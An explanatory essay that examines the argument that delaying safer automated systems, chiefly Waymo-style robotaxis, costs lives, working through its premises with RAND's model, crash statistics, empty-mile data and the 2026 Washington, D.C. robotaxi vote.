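# The cost-of-delay argument for safer automated systems, from self-driving cars to war planning

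## The argument and its four premises

The cost-of-delay argument holds that if an automated system is safer than the people it would replace, anyone who withholds or postpones it is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. People make the argument most often about self-driving cars. About 100 people a day die on American roads, and driverless taxi companies have now logged enough miles to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Similar reasoning appears in military debates, where some writers hold that keeping a person in charge of a weapon or a war plan leads to the deaths of soldiers and civilians. The argument rests on four premises, but the people who make it in public seldom state more than one or two.

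### The argument in public use

Mark Rosekind made an early version of the argument in 2016, when he ran the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. He told a symposium that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before and asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quotes him and describes a model that two of the research institute's analysts built to answer his question. In one pair of the model's scenarios, introducing the vehicles early saved about half a million more lives by 2070 than waiting did. Rosekind objected to the demand for a perfect car but accused nobody, and his "we" included himself.

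In October 2016, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, complained to reporters that the press covered crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and neglected the 1.2 million people who die each year in ordinary cars. If a negative article has the effect that "you effectively dissuade people from using an autonomous vehicle, you're killing people", he said, as quoted in The Independent and Inverse. Journalists cannot ban self-driving cars, so his accusation depends on a reader being put off by the coverage, driving herself and crashing.

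Musk's numbers were also weak. He had just said that what really matters is "the absolute safety level", which is a sensible standard. But he then compared a few Autopilot crashes with a worldwide death toll without adjusting for exposure, the amount of activity over which harm is counted. Autopilot did a tiny share of the world's driving in 2016, so it would have had few crashes however safe or unsafe it was. At that point, Musk was still predicting that his technology would be at least twice as safe as a human driver.

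Nine years later, the argument could draw on crash data. In a New York Times essay of December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin wrote that the crash figures of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that shares a parent with Google, were good enough to make faster adoption a matter of public health. He compared the situation to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone the placebo. The comparison is useful because it brings in two assumptions. The first is that the groups being compared are alike. A trial achieves this by assigning patients at random, but nobody assigned Waymo's trips that way. The second, which is also open to question, is that a city council has the same kind of duty to everyone who uses its streets as doctors running a trial have to the patients on the placebo.

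John Stossel went furthest, writing in the magazine Reason in July 2026 that politicians who slow the arrival of self-driving cars "have blood on their hands". He had interviewed Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator who wants to ban taxis and hired cars without a human at the wheel. Sepulveda said he could not support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. Stossel told him that the ban would kill more people than three notorious serial killers, who killed about 80 between them, because human-driven cars kill more than that every day. The comparison is wrong because the daily figure covers crashes of every kind in every state, while Sepulveda's ban would affect only hired vehicles in one state. The ban would be responsible only for the deaths that robotaxis in New York would have prevented. Those might exceed 80 over enough years, but the national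 daily toll doesn't show that they would.

Some writers extend the argument to oppose slowing artificial intelligence in general. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that it is a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing.

### The premises, one at a time

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

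1. The system causes fewer deaths than the people it replaces, doing the same work under the same conditions (the safety premise).
2. Once allowed, the system takes over work that people now do, rather than adding to it (the replacement premise).
3. The deaths that earlier use would have prevented count against those who delayed it (the responsibility premise).
4. No other cost of deployment, such as a shared failure or lost accountability, outweighs the lives saved (the balance premise).

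Therefore, those who withhold or postpone the system cost the lives it would have saved, and must answer for them.

A small example shows what each premise contributes. All its figures are invented. Suppose that an activity kills 1,000 people a year, and that a new system cuts deaths per unit of activity by 80 per cent. The system takes over a tenth of the activity. People doing that tenth would have killed 100; the system kills 20. The year's total falls from 1,000 to 920, and a defender of the argument will say that each year of delay costs 80 lives:

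1,000 deaths × 0.1 (share taken over) × 0.8 (reduction) × 1 year = 80

The 80 per cent and the 80 deaths are easy to confuse. A system that is 80 per cent safer prevents 80 per cent of deaths only if it does all the work. Here it does a tenth of the work, so it prevents 8 per cent of deaths.

If the safety premise is false and the system is only as safe as the people it replaces, delay causes no extra deaths. If it kills a fifth more than they would, 120 people die where 100 would have died, and delay saves 20. The premise can also fail in part if the comparison isn't made "under the same conditions". Every system has an operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which its makers designed it to work and the authorities permit it to. If the tenth it takes over is the easiest tenth, where people would have killed only 40, and the system kills 20 there, it saves 20 lives a year,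 a quarter of the headline figure. The benchmark, the human death rate used for comparison, has to come from that same easy tenth.

The replacement premise gets less attention than it deserves. Suppose the system is as safe as advertised, but people still make all the trips they made before and the system adds a tenth more. The original 1,000 deaths still happen, and the system adds 20, raising the total to 1,020. The extra trips may well be worth having, since someone wanted them, but they save no lives, so delaying the system would cause no deaths. Real cases will mostly fall between full replacement and pure addition, with some trips replacing human driving and others being new.

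Without the responsibility premise, it is still true that eighty people a year would have lived, and that is a strong reason to allow the system. But the accusation no longer follows, whether Musk's "you're killing people" or Stossel's blood on the hands. Someone can think a council chose the worse policy without thinking it killed anybody, just as one can criticise a thin health budget without calling the finance minister a murderer. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether this distinction holds when the deaths are predictable.

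The argument concerns statistical victims, people whose deaths can be predicted from a rate but who cannot be named in advance. *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, by the economist Veronique de Rugy (2026), opens with a woman in Los Angeles who avoids becoming one of them, because the car in her path this year had no human driver. De Rugy points out that no one will ever learn the woman's name and that her safe return home will make no headlines. Defenders of the argument think this anonymity explains why politicians neglect her but does not excuse them. Critics can accept that and still ask why a legislator who was not involved should be held responsible for a crash that a drunk driver caused.

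The remaining premise, the balance premise, concerns whether deployment may cause harms that offset the 80 lives saved each year. The clearest example is a shared failure, in which one fault affects many copies of a system at once. If a single bad software update kills 1,000 people once in ten years, it causes an average of 100 deaths a year, more than the system prevents. Nine years of excellent records would give no hint of it. Deployment may also cause harms other than deaths, such as lost wages or the loss of anyone to hold to account when the system kills. The argument needs some way to weigh these against the 80 lives saved. Simply counting deaths assumes that the other harms are small.

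The four premises need different kinds of support. Crash data can test the first, and traffic data the second. No measurement can test the third, so a better safety record barely affects the charge of killing. The fourth needs estimates of rare events and a judgment about what else matters.

### Withholding, delaying and overriding

People who make the argument tend to use "delay" for three different acts. Withholding a system means never allowing it, delaying it means allowing it later, and overriding it means having the system but rejecting its output in a particular case. Sepulveda's proposal is withholding, as long as it has no end date.

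In the example, each year of withholding the system leads to 80 additional deaths. A two-year delay leads to 160, but two years of testing could reveal a fault that would have killed 1,000 people. Withholding the system produces no such knowledge unless someone uses the time to learn, so a fair assessment of a delay has to take into account how the time is used.

The effect of overriding an automated system depends on which outputs a person rejects, so it cannot be inferred from the system's average safety. Suppose a person rejects one output in fifty. If she is good at spotting the system's mistakes, her vetoes save lives beyond those the system saves. If she rejects sound and faulty outputs indiscriminately, she loses part of the safety gained by using the system. The claim that the system is safer than people is not enough to determine which will happen, because it compares the system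 with people working alone, not with a person and a system working together.

Overriding matters most when the argument is applied beyond driving, as when writers such as the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan apply it to weapons. Three terms are standard there. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before the system takes it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, forecasts or plans for a person to accept or reject. Banning an autonomous weapon means withholding it. Requiring a human in the loop lets a person override the system at every use, and an officer who rejects a decision-support system's plan has overridden it once.

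### A delay for other reasons

People who delay automated systems often have concerns other than safety, though talk of the cost of delay suggests that they are merely too worried about it. In Washington, D.C., the law lets companies test autonomous vehicles only with a human safety driver behind the wheel. Charles Allen, a member of the D.C. Council, introduced a bill in May 2026 to let robotaxis carry paying passengers. WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026) counted 81 witnesses besides government officials at a hearing in July. Jaime Contreras, an executive of the service workers' union SEIU, called robotaxis a "job killer" and said that many of his members, cleaners and security officers among them, drive for Uber or Lyft as a second or third job. Teamsters Local 639's *DC Teamsters, Labor Coalition Demand City Council Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (2026) quoted a member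 who said that the well-being of people like her "should not be the price our society pays for innovation". Those who spoke in favour included a man who cannot drive and a woman who is legally blind. Their testimony is as relevant to the balance premise as the drivers' is, since it concerns a benefit of deployment that a count of deaths would leave out.

Allen then rewrote the bill. According to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, the new text capped the fleet at 800 vehicles across all operators, with service to begin by 2028, and gave rideshare drivers and maintenance workers the right to organise. In November 2026 the bill failed on a three-to-three tie in the Council's transportation committee. Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* confirms the defeat. Reem Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, in Reason,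 reports that Allen, Phil Mendelson and Christina Henderson voted in favour, and Janeese Lewis George, Zachary Parker and Elissa Silverman voted against.

Ibrahim attributes the result mainly to worry about existing workers, and Parker's own words support her in his case. He said that he supported bringing the vehicles to the District, and that his concerns included "impacts on existing jobs" and the people who stood to lose out. But her magazine had been campaigning for the cars, and Fox 5 DC reported a wider mix of objections. Lewis George, by then the mayor-elect, said that the technology was still in a test phase and that the city could not be a "guinea pig". Opponents also mentioned motorcades, protests and crowds of pedestrians, which are less common in other cities. Jobs were a leading reason for the vote, and at least one member stressed them, but safety was also a concern.

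The motive for a delay makes no difference to the first two premises, since a crash that a robotaxi would have avoided happens whether the council acted out of caution or to protect wages. It matters a good deal to the other two. A legislator who delays in order to test is trying to save lives and may be mistaken about how. One who delays to protect incomes is weighing something else against safety, and should explain why it matters so much. De Rugy makes this kind of complaint about unions. She argues that they could spend their effort on retraining and certification, but instead lobby to preserve the job as it is, which in this industry leads to deaths. Her complaint has force, since a city can compensate drivers without keeping the safer cars out. Allen's original bill included a workforce fund that the operators would have paid for.

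The opponents answer that protections are easier to win before the companies arrive than after. Allen used the same reasoning to argue for passing the bill, saying that cities had made a mistake in letting Uber and Lyft enter without rules. Both sides wanted rules in place first, but they disagreed about whether these rules were good enough to accept without further bargaining.

The number of lives at stake in that vote can be roughly estimated. Suppose the 800 permitted cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 40 million miles. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and de Rugy gives 36,640 road deaths for 2025, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering the robotaxis' distance would kill slightly fewer than one person every two years. With the invented 80 per cent reduction, and if every robotaxi trip replaced a human-driven one,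 the fleet would prevent about one death every three years, starting in 2028. The true figure could differ severalfold, because city streets are unlike the national average, and injuries would be far more numerous than deaths. The vote may also have encouraged other cities to refuse. Still, the estimate is far below 100 deaths a day. The three members who voted no should still give a reason, but at this scale drivers' livelihoods could conceivably be one.

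## Estimating the deaths that delay causes

The Washington estimate covered one fleet in one city. In 2017 two RAND analysts, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tried to answer Rosekind's question for the whole country over half a century. Their figure of half a million lives came from a simple model, and its size depends on the inputs they used.

### The RAND model

The model does yearly bookkeeping. For each year it takes the miles that Americans drive, divides them between automated and ordinary cars, multiplies each part by its own death rate and adds the results. It then does the same for a future without automated cars. The difference is the number of lives that the cars save that year, or cost if it is negative. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what a user has to supply:

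- when automated cars go on sale, and how fast and how far they spread;
- how safe they are at launch, and how safe they become;
- whether cars already sold can receive the improvements;
- how much the cars change the total amount of driving;
- how fast driving would have grown without them;
- how much safer ordinary cars become in the meantime.

Nobody knew any of these things in 2017, and Kalra and Groves say their model does not predict them. It calculates a number of deaths from a user's guesses.

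*The Enemy of Good* compares three policies across 500 futures, each with different assumptions about automated and ordinary cars, to avoid depending on a single guess. The permissive policy lets companies sell automated cars to the public once the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The two stricter policies make companies wait until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reproduces the main results. The permissive policy saved more lives than either stricter policy in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all conditions over 30 years, when the difference was often more than half a million lives. The summary of the full report, RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, adds that waiting at best saved about as many lives in the long run. That happened when the cars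 improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

The conclusion's holding in every future is limited evidence because the same equations produced all of them. It shows that the conclusion survives changes to the inputs within the range the analysts chose. The futures can't be used to test events the model leaves out, such as hackers taking over the cars, a risk Said (2017) noted in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

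RAND set out two of the futures in detail.

| | Selling early | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average driver | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A much cruder calculation also finds that selling early saves about 1.9 times as many lives as waiting. It assumes that road deaths stay at 37,000 a year, roughly the 2016 figure, that the automated share of driving rises in a straight line to 80 per cent, and that the early cars improve steadily between 2020 and 2035. On these assumptions, selling early saves about 777,000 lives by 2070, and waiting saves about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's because its scenario has travel growing, and deaths with it.

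In the crude version, only about 111,000 of the 777,000 lives saved come before 2040, while the waiting policy keeps the cars off the market. The rest come later, because by 2040 the early policy has already automated two-fifths of driving, while the waiting policy is starting from nothing and needs decades to catch up. About 70 per cent of the gap between the policies opens after the delay has ended.

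If the early cars never become more than 10 per cent safer, the ranking reverses, and selling early saves about 89,000 lives, less than a quarter of what waiting saves. The case for selling early therefore depends on the cars getting much better after launch, and on older cars receiving the improvements or leaving the road.

It also depends on the cars getting better *because* they are on the road. If engineers could have made the cars 90 per cent safer by 2025 with small test fleets and simulators, and selling them to the public would not have achieved this any sooner, both policies would save about 800,000 lives under RAND's assumption that people adopt nearly perfect cars in 30 years rather than 40. Kalra and Groves found this rough tie and dismissed it.

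They dismissed it because the software learns from experience, and small fleets with a safety driver in each car gather experience slowly. Kalra compared the cars to new human drivers, whom the state licenses at a fairly low standard because they need to be on the road to become good. The comparison is fair, and the case for the cars is even stronger, since a lesson learned by one car can reach every other car in the fleet. But the comparison doesn't show how many cars the software needs to learn from.

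### What happened after 2020

In 2020, nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision, let alone one shown to be 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Driverless cars reached the public as taxis instead. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, the state's regulators fully approved two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to run driverless taxis in San Francisco in August 2023. Cruise stopped operating within months because of safety and regulatory problems. By September 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers for nearly five million miles a month in California. A year later, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 rides there in one month. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on running robotaxi fleets, cites an Associated Press report from February 2026 that put Waymo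 in ten major American markets.

Five million miles a month is about 0.002 per cent of American driving. If the crash figures that impressed Slotkin hold up, Waymo became much safer than human drivers while driving so few miles, which looks a good deal like rapid improvement without widespread deployment. Waymo's case differs somewhat from the one Kalra and Groves had in mind, because its cars were already on public roads without drivers and worked in chosen cities, while the model concerned cars that anyone could buy and take anywhere. Still, Waymo's record weakens the assumption that most of their result depends on.

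The 1.1 million is therefore a 2017 projection based on a start date that was missed, not a count of deaths since 2020. Even under the early-sale scenario, the crude version gives only about 4,000 lives saved in the first six years, because few people would have owned the cars by then and the cars would not have been very good.

### The analysts' own reservations

Kalra and Groves did not recommend approving cars that were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, because they worried about a backlash. Kalra said that if a fairly safe car killed somebody and the public turned against the technology, progress in the industry could stop, with potentially the greatest loss of life of all. Groves told Said that an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years". The two launch dates in RAND's scenarios are also 20 years apart, so a backlash that long could wipe out the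 head start from selling early. The report ends by suggesting that a standard somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect" may save the most lives. Cruise's withdrawal was a mild test of the feared backlash, and the damage stayed largely with one company.

The other reservation is that there was no agreed way to tell when a car had reached a threshold. All three policies assume a regulator who can distinguish a car 10 per cent safer than human drivers from one 10 per cent more dangerous. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, had found that cars would have to drive millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". If so, a regulator applying the 10 per cent rule would have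 to approve cars before learning whether they met it. A regulator who requires cars to be 75 per cent safer could greatly overestimate a car's safety and still approve one that is safer than human drivers.

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, was blunter. Quoted in Mozes (2017), *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, he called the analysis "deeply speculative" but agreed that the cars would probably reduce crashes a great deal. He expected ordinary and automated vehicles to share the roads for decades.

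RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. RAND stated that neither he nor those companies influenced the report. It paid for the work with gifts from its supporters and its own income, and put the study through peer review. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and RAND published an interactive version that lets readers change the main assumptions. Sympathy for the industry could still affect judgments about which futures are plausible, and the tie between the policies drops out of view because of one such judgment.

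### Added travel and empty miles

One of the model's inputs is the effect of automated cars on how much driving takes place. A short formula shows why this effect can determine whether robotaxis save any lives.

Suppose that a system does U units of work, such as miles, and that a fraction r of them replaces human work. People kill at a rate of h per mile and the system at a rate of a. The human driving that disappears would have caused rUh deaths. The system causes Ua deaths, whatever its miles replaced. So:

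lives saved = U(rh − a)

In the invented example, Uh is 100 deaths a year and Ua is 20, so full replacement saves 80 lives a year. If only half of the automated miles replace human driving (r = 0.5), the saving falls to 50 − 20 = 30. At r = 0.2 the saving is zero, and below that automated driving causes more deaths than it prevents.

Halving r removes more than half of the benefit because the system's own 20 deaths remain. The system breaks even when r = a/h, its death rate as a share of the human one. A car that is 80 per cent safer breaks even when a fifth of its miles replace human driving. A car that is 10 per cent safer, the kind RAND's permissive policy would allow, breaks even when nine-tenths of its miles replace human driving.

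Robotaxis fall short of r = 1 even when every passenger would otherwise have gone by car, because they drive empty between customers. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) describes a study by a transport research programme at Hunter College and Open Plans, a campaign group that shares a parent company with Streetsblog. For each mile with a passenger, a Waymo in California drives 0.71 miles empty, while Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49. A robotaxi therefore drives 1.71 miles to carry someone one mile, 14.8 per cent more than the 1.49 miles a human-driven hire car drives.

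Putting those figures into the example gives a different saving for each kind of trip that the robotaxi replaces.

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Human-driven miles avoided per 1.71 robotaxi miles | r | Lives saved a year in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 1.49 | 0.87 | 67 |
| Driven their own car | 1.00 | 0.58 | 38 |
| Taken a bus or train, walked or stayed at home | 0 | 0 | −20 |

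The table assumes that a private car makes no empty trips and that the bus runs anyway. It slightly overstates the risk from robotaxis, because an empty car can kill someone outside it but not a passenger.

Streetsblog NYC (2026) argued that Waymo can improve safety only if it replaces personal car trips on a large scale, and reported that the company had offered no proof that it does. The argument is right about the national death toll, which cannot fall far unless people leave their own cars at home, because hired cars do only a small part of the country's driving. But replacing an Uber saves more lives per robotaxi mile than replacing a private car, because the Uber also drives empty between fares. The article also reported that total miles driven in San Francisco have gone up since Waymo arrived. That proves little, since traffic also depends on office work and tourism, but it gives no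 support to the idea that robotaxis have taken other cars off the streets.

Waymo disputes the New York comparison. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), the company's policy development and research manager writes that about 40 per cent of all ride-hailing miles are empty, with or without a human driver, and that dense cities such as New York have fewer empty miles because the next passenger is closer. Waymo also has a reason to cut empty miles, since it pays for them, whereas Uber and Lyft leave their drivers to pay. Some figures support Waymo. Streetsblog SF (2026) reports that the average empty stretch between Waymo trips has fallen from 28 minutes in 2023 to 18.

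Parking between rides could cut empty miles further. Waymo asked researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Irvine campuses to model its cars waiting at the kerb, and they found that empty miles fell by more than 60 per cent. That would reduce 0.71 empty miles to about 0.28 and raise the middle row of the table from 38 lives to about 58. Researchers at Hunter College expect empty miles to rise in New York instead, because the cars would struggle to find parking. In California, the cars are parked for about 58 per cent of the time they are empty. If that share were only 25 per cent in New York, the researchers estimate that the cars would add another 62,000 miles of traffic a day. The city's parking rules would then affect how many lives the cars save, which neither side in the argument about delay usually considers.

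The same study estimates that 2,000 additional robotaxis would add 293,800 miles a day from trips that would not otherwise have happened, or about 107 million miles a year. At the national death rate, reduced by the hypothetical 80 per cent, those miles would cause only about one death every four years.

On average, researchers expect self-driving cars to increase travel modestly. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review that combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found an average rise of 5.95 per cent in total vehicle miles. These are research estimates, not measurements of traffic. Futurism's *Self-Driving Cars Slated to Clog Roads With Horrendous Congestion* attributes the rise to cars travelling empty and to people who can afford it leaving buses and trains.

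Suppose, in the invented example, that automated cars take over a tenth of human driving and also add the whole 5.95 per cent in extra travel. If they are 80 per cent safer, they still save 68 lives a year, compared with 80 without the extra travel. If they are only 10 per cent safer, they cause about 44 extra deaths a year. Added travel therefore has little effect on the case for a much safer car, but it can outweigh the benefits of a marginally safer one. This is a stronger reason for RAND's middle ground than public nervousness about robots.

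The review covered both shared and privately owned cars, which may be used quite differently. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) warns against treating them alike. A private automated car may drive home empty after dropping its owner at work, and its owner may accept a longer commute because she can sleep through it. RAND's scenarios concerned private cars, so today's robotaxi figures are a poor guide to the model's travel input.

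### The limiting factor

The formula gives the lives saved by the cars on the road. To find the lives lost because of a rule, one has to know how many more cars, if any, would have been on the road without it.

In the example, the system was ready to take over 10 per cent of the activity, and a year's delay cost 80 lives. Suppose that factories could have supplied only enough cars for 2 per cent. Then the delay costs 16:

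1,000 deaths × 0.02 (share that factories could supply) × 0.8 (reduction) × 1 year = 16

If no cars were ready, the delay would cause no deaths that year. Anyone who accuses a regulator of killing 80 people is assuming that the regulator was the only thing keeping the cars off the road.

Often something other than the regulator holds driverless cars back. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute, a Canadian research group, lists heavy rain and snow, unpaved and unmapped roads, and a price that many motorists will be reluctant to pay. In California, driverless taxis stayed below half a million passenger miles a month until the middle of 2024, although the state had approved full service in August 2023. Too few cars, caution or Cruise's troubles may have held the companies back, but the lack of a licence didn't. In RAND's waiting scenario, regulations cause the whole twenty-year gap, but in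 2020 people couldn't have bought a safe driverless car under any regulations, because nobody had built one.

The test matters more for a single city than for a country. Suppose Waymo can build a fixed number of cars a year and several cities want them. If Washington refuses its 800, the company can send them elsewhere, where they will prevent roughly as many crashes. Washington's residents lose the protection, but the vote causes almost no additional deaths nationwide. The previous section's estimate of about one death every three years holds for the city but probably overstates the loss to the country.

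Defenders of the argument reasonably reply that companies decide how many cars to build after looking at how many cities will take them, so a series of refusals can contribute to the shortage that is later used to excuse them. This is plausible over five or ten years but weak over one. A critic who says that the cars weren't available therefore has to ask whether the rules discouraged companies from building them. An advocate who counts deaths from this year's delay has to show that the cars were ready. Idle vehicles or a company's pending application to launch would be decent evidence that they were.

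### Other road-safety measures

Campaigners for safer streets often answer the cost-of-delay argument by complaining that cities are slow to adopt measures already known to prevent many road deaths. If delaying robotaxis causes deaths, so does delaying these measures. Helsinki had no traffic deaths in the twelve months to July 2025, after years of slowing traffic and rebuilding streets. Hoboken, in New Jersey, went more than seven years from 2017 without one after it lowered speed limits and kept parked cars away from street corners so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other. Hoboken has only about 60,000 people, so a single year without a death could easily be chance, but seven in a row are hard to attribute to luck.

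This argument does not justify delay, because a city can repaint its corners and license robotaxis in the same year. If the city also neglects its junctions, the deaths that robotaxis would have prevented still count as a harm of delay. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018), a RAND plan for ending American road deaths by 2050, recommends both expanding the laws, enforcement and road design that already work and speeding up safer vehicle technology.

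The measures might compete for money, because officials can't afford all of them. *Costs and Effectiveness of Interventions to Reduce Motor Vehicle–Related Injuries and Deaths* (Ecola, Ringel and colleagues, 2018) describes an online tool that helps officials choose among up to 14 existing measures for a given budget. But private companies pay for robotaxis, so licensing them takes little from a road-safety budget. The conflict over kerb space is more serious. Waymo wants its cars to wait at the kerb, and Hoboken's method depends on keeping parts of the kerb clear. Waymo says that it stations no more than one car on each side of a block, which would leave room for both if cities enforce that limit.

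The objection is stronger as a point about scale. Suppose, in the invented example, that better street design halves the death rate for every kind of driver, robotaxis included. That alone cuts the year's deaths from 1,000 to 500. Robotaxis alone, doing a tenth of the driving, cut them to 920. With both, the total is 460, so robotaxis save 40 lives instead of 80, because there are fewer deaths left to prevent. The halving is a guess, and few cities would manage it quickly. But as long as robotaxis do a small part of the driving, a modest improvement to the streets that everyone uses can save more people than a large improvement in a few cars. A council can reasonably turn robotaxis away because it prefers to fix its streets, if it then does so.

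## Showing that a system is safer

Any choice between licensing robotaxis and rebuilding junctions depends on how much safer the robotaxis are, and the 80 per cent figure used so far is invented. Almost all the real evidence comes from Waymo, because no other American operator publishes the mileage needed to work out a crash rate. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets, and outside researchers have checked the early part of it. But the cost-of-delay argument is about deaths, and Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for a firm comparison of death rates.

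### Building a fair comparison

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself. Comparing those reports with police statistics would make any robotaxi look much more dangerous than it is. Until the agency changed the rule in 2025, scraping the car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. Waymo calculates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Human drivers, by contrast, report only about half of their crashes and two-thirds of those that injure somebody.

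The most complete independent attempt to make the two sets of records match is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Eric Teoh and his colleagues took the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then the incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes.

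They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted crashes that set off an airbag, because airbags go off in harder impacts and cost a lot to replace. They left out crashes after which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Of the 736 crashes, 159 met that standard. Waymo had 89 of those, 64 of them in cars with no human driver.

A crash count doesn't show how safe a system is unless the miles driven are also known. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes in the same data, and nobody outside the company can say whether that is a lot, because companies have to report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, which was about 50 million driverless miles over the study period. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same years. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes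 than human drivers, 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 85 per cent fewer crashes that involved no other vehicle.

Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is 1.28 per million. If that is 68 per cent below the human rate, human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. Chance could easily put the count anywhere between about 49 and 82, so the true reduction probably lies between 59 and 75 per cent. The coders' judgment is a bigger worry than chance, since they excluded more than three-quarters of the crashes they read. But for the Waymo rate to equal the human rate, they would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 crashes of driverless Waymos, more than twice as many as they kept.

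The result varies by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, but Waymo only began limited service there in 2024 and the sample was small.

San Francisco's figure may be partly due to the benchmark. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that, during early testing, Waymo's cars drove in parts of the city where people crash less often than the county average. After the commercial launch they spent more time in dense districts, and the crash rate expected of human drivers on their routes rose to more than 30 per cent above the county's. If the institute's benchmark reflects the county as a whole, the 35 per cent reduction should be about 50 per cent. Scanlon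 and his co-authors all work for Waymo, but anyone can check this point because the company publishes where its cars drive.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo instead leaves minor scrapes out of its headline figures and counts outcomes that are easier to identify: any injury, an airbag going off, or a serious injury or death. It takes its human benchmarks from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the peer-reviewed account of the method and another paper by the company's staff.

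In September 2026, Waymo published results covering 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from the company's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
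| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's advantage in injury crashes remains large without the allowance for unreported injuries. Without it, the human rate drops by about a third and the advantage shrinks from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such allowance for serious-injury or airbag crashes, because it has no good estimate of how many of those go unreported.

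The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters more. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in those counties, including drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. That is the right benchmark for measuring how the cars change safety on today's roads. But the cost-of-delay argument should compare the cars with the drivers they replace, and when a robotaxi replaces an Uber, that driver is probably sober. Waymo points out that there are no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage. If taxi drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would fall to 64 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

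Waymo went further in its announcement, claiming that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That assumes human drivers would otherwise have driven every mile Waymo's cars drove, including the empty ones. If each passenger had instead gone by private car, and half of the robotaxis' miles were empty, as roughly half now are in California, human drivers would have covered only half the distance and had about 512 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 183 over all their miles, so they would have avoided about 330.

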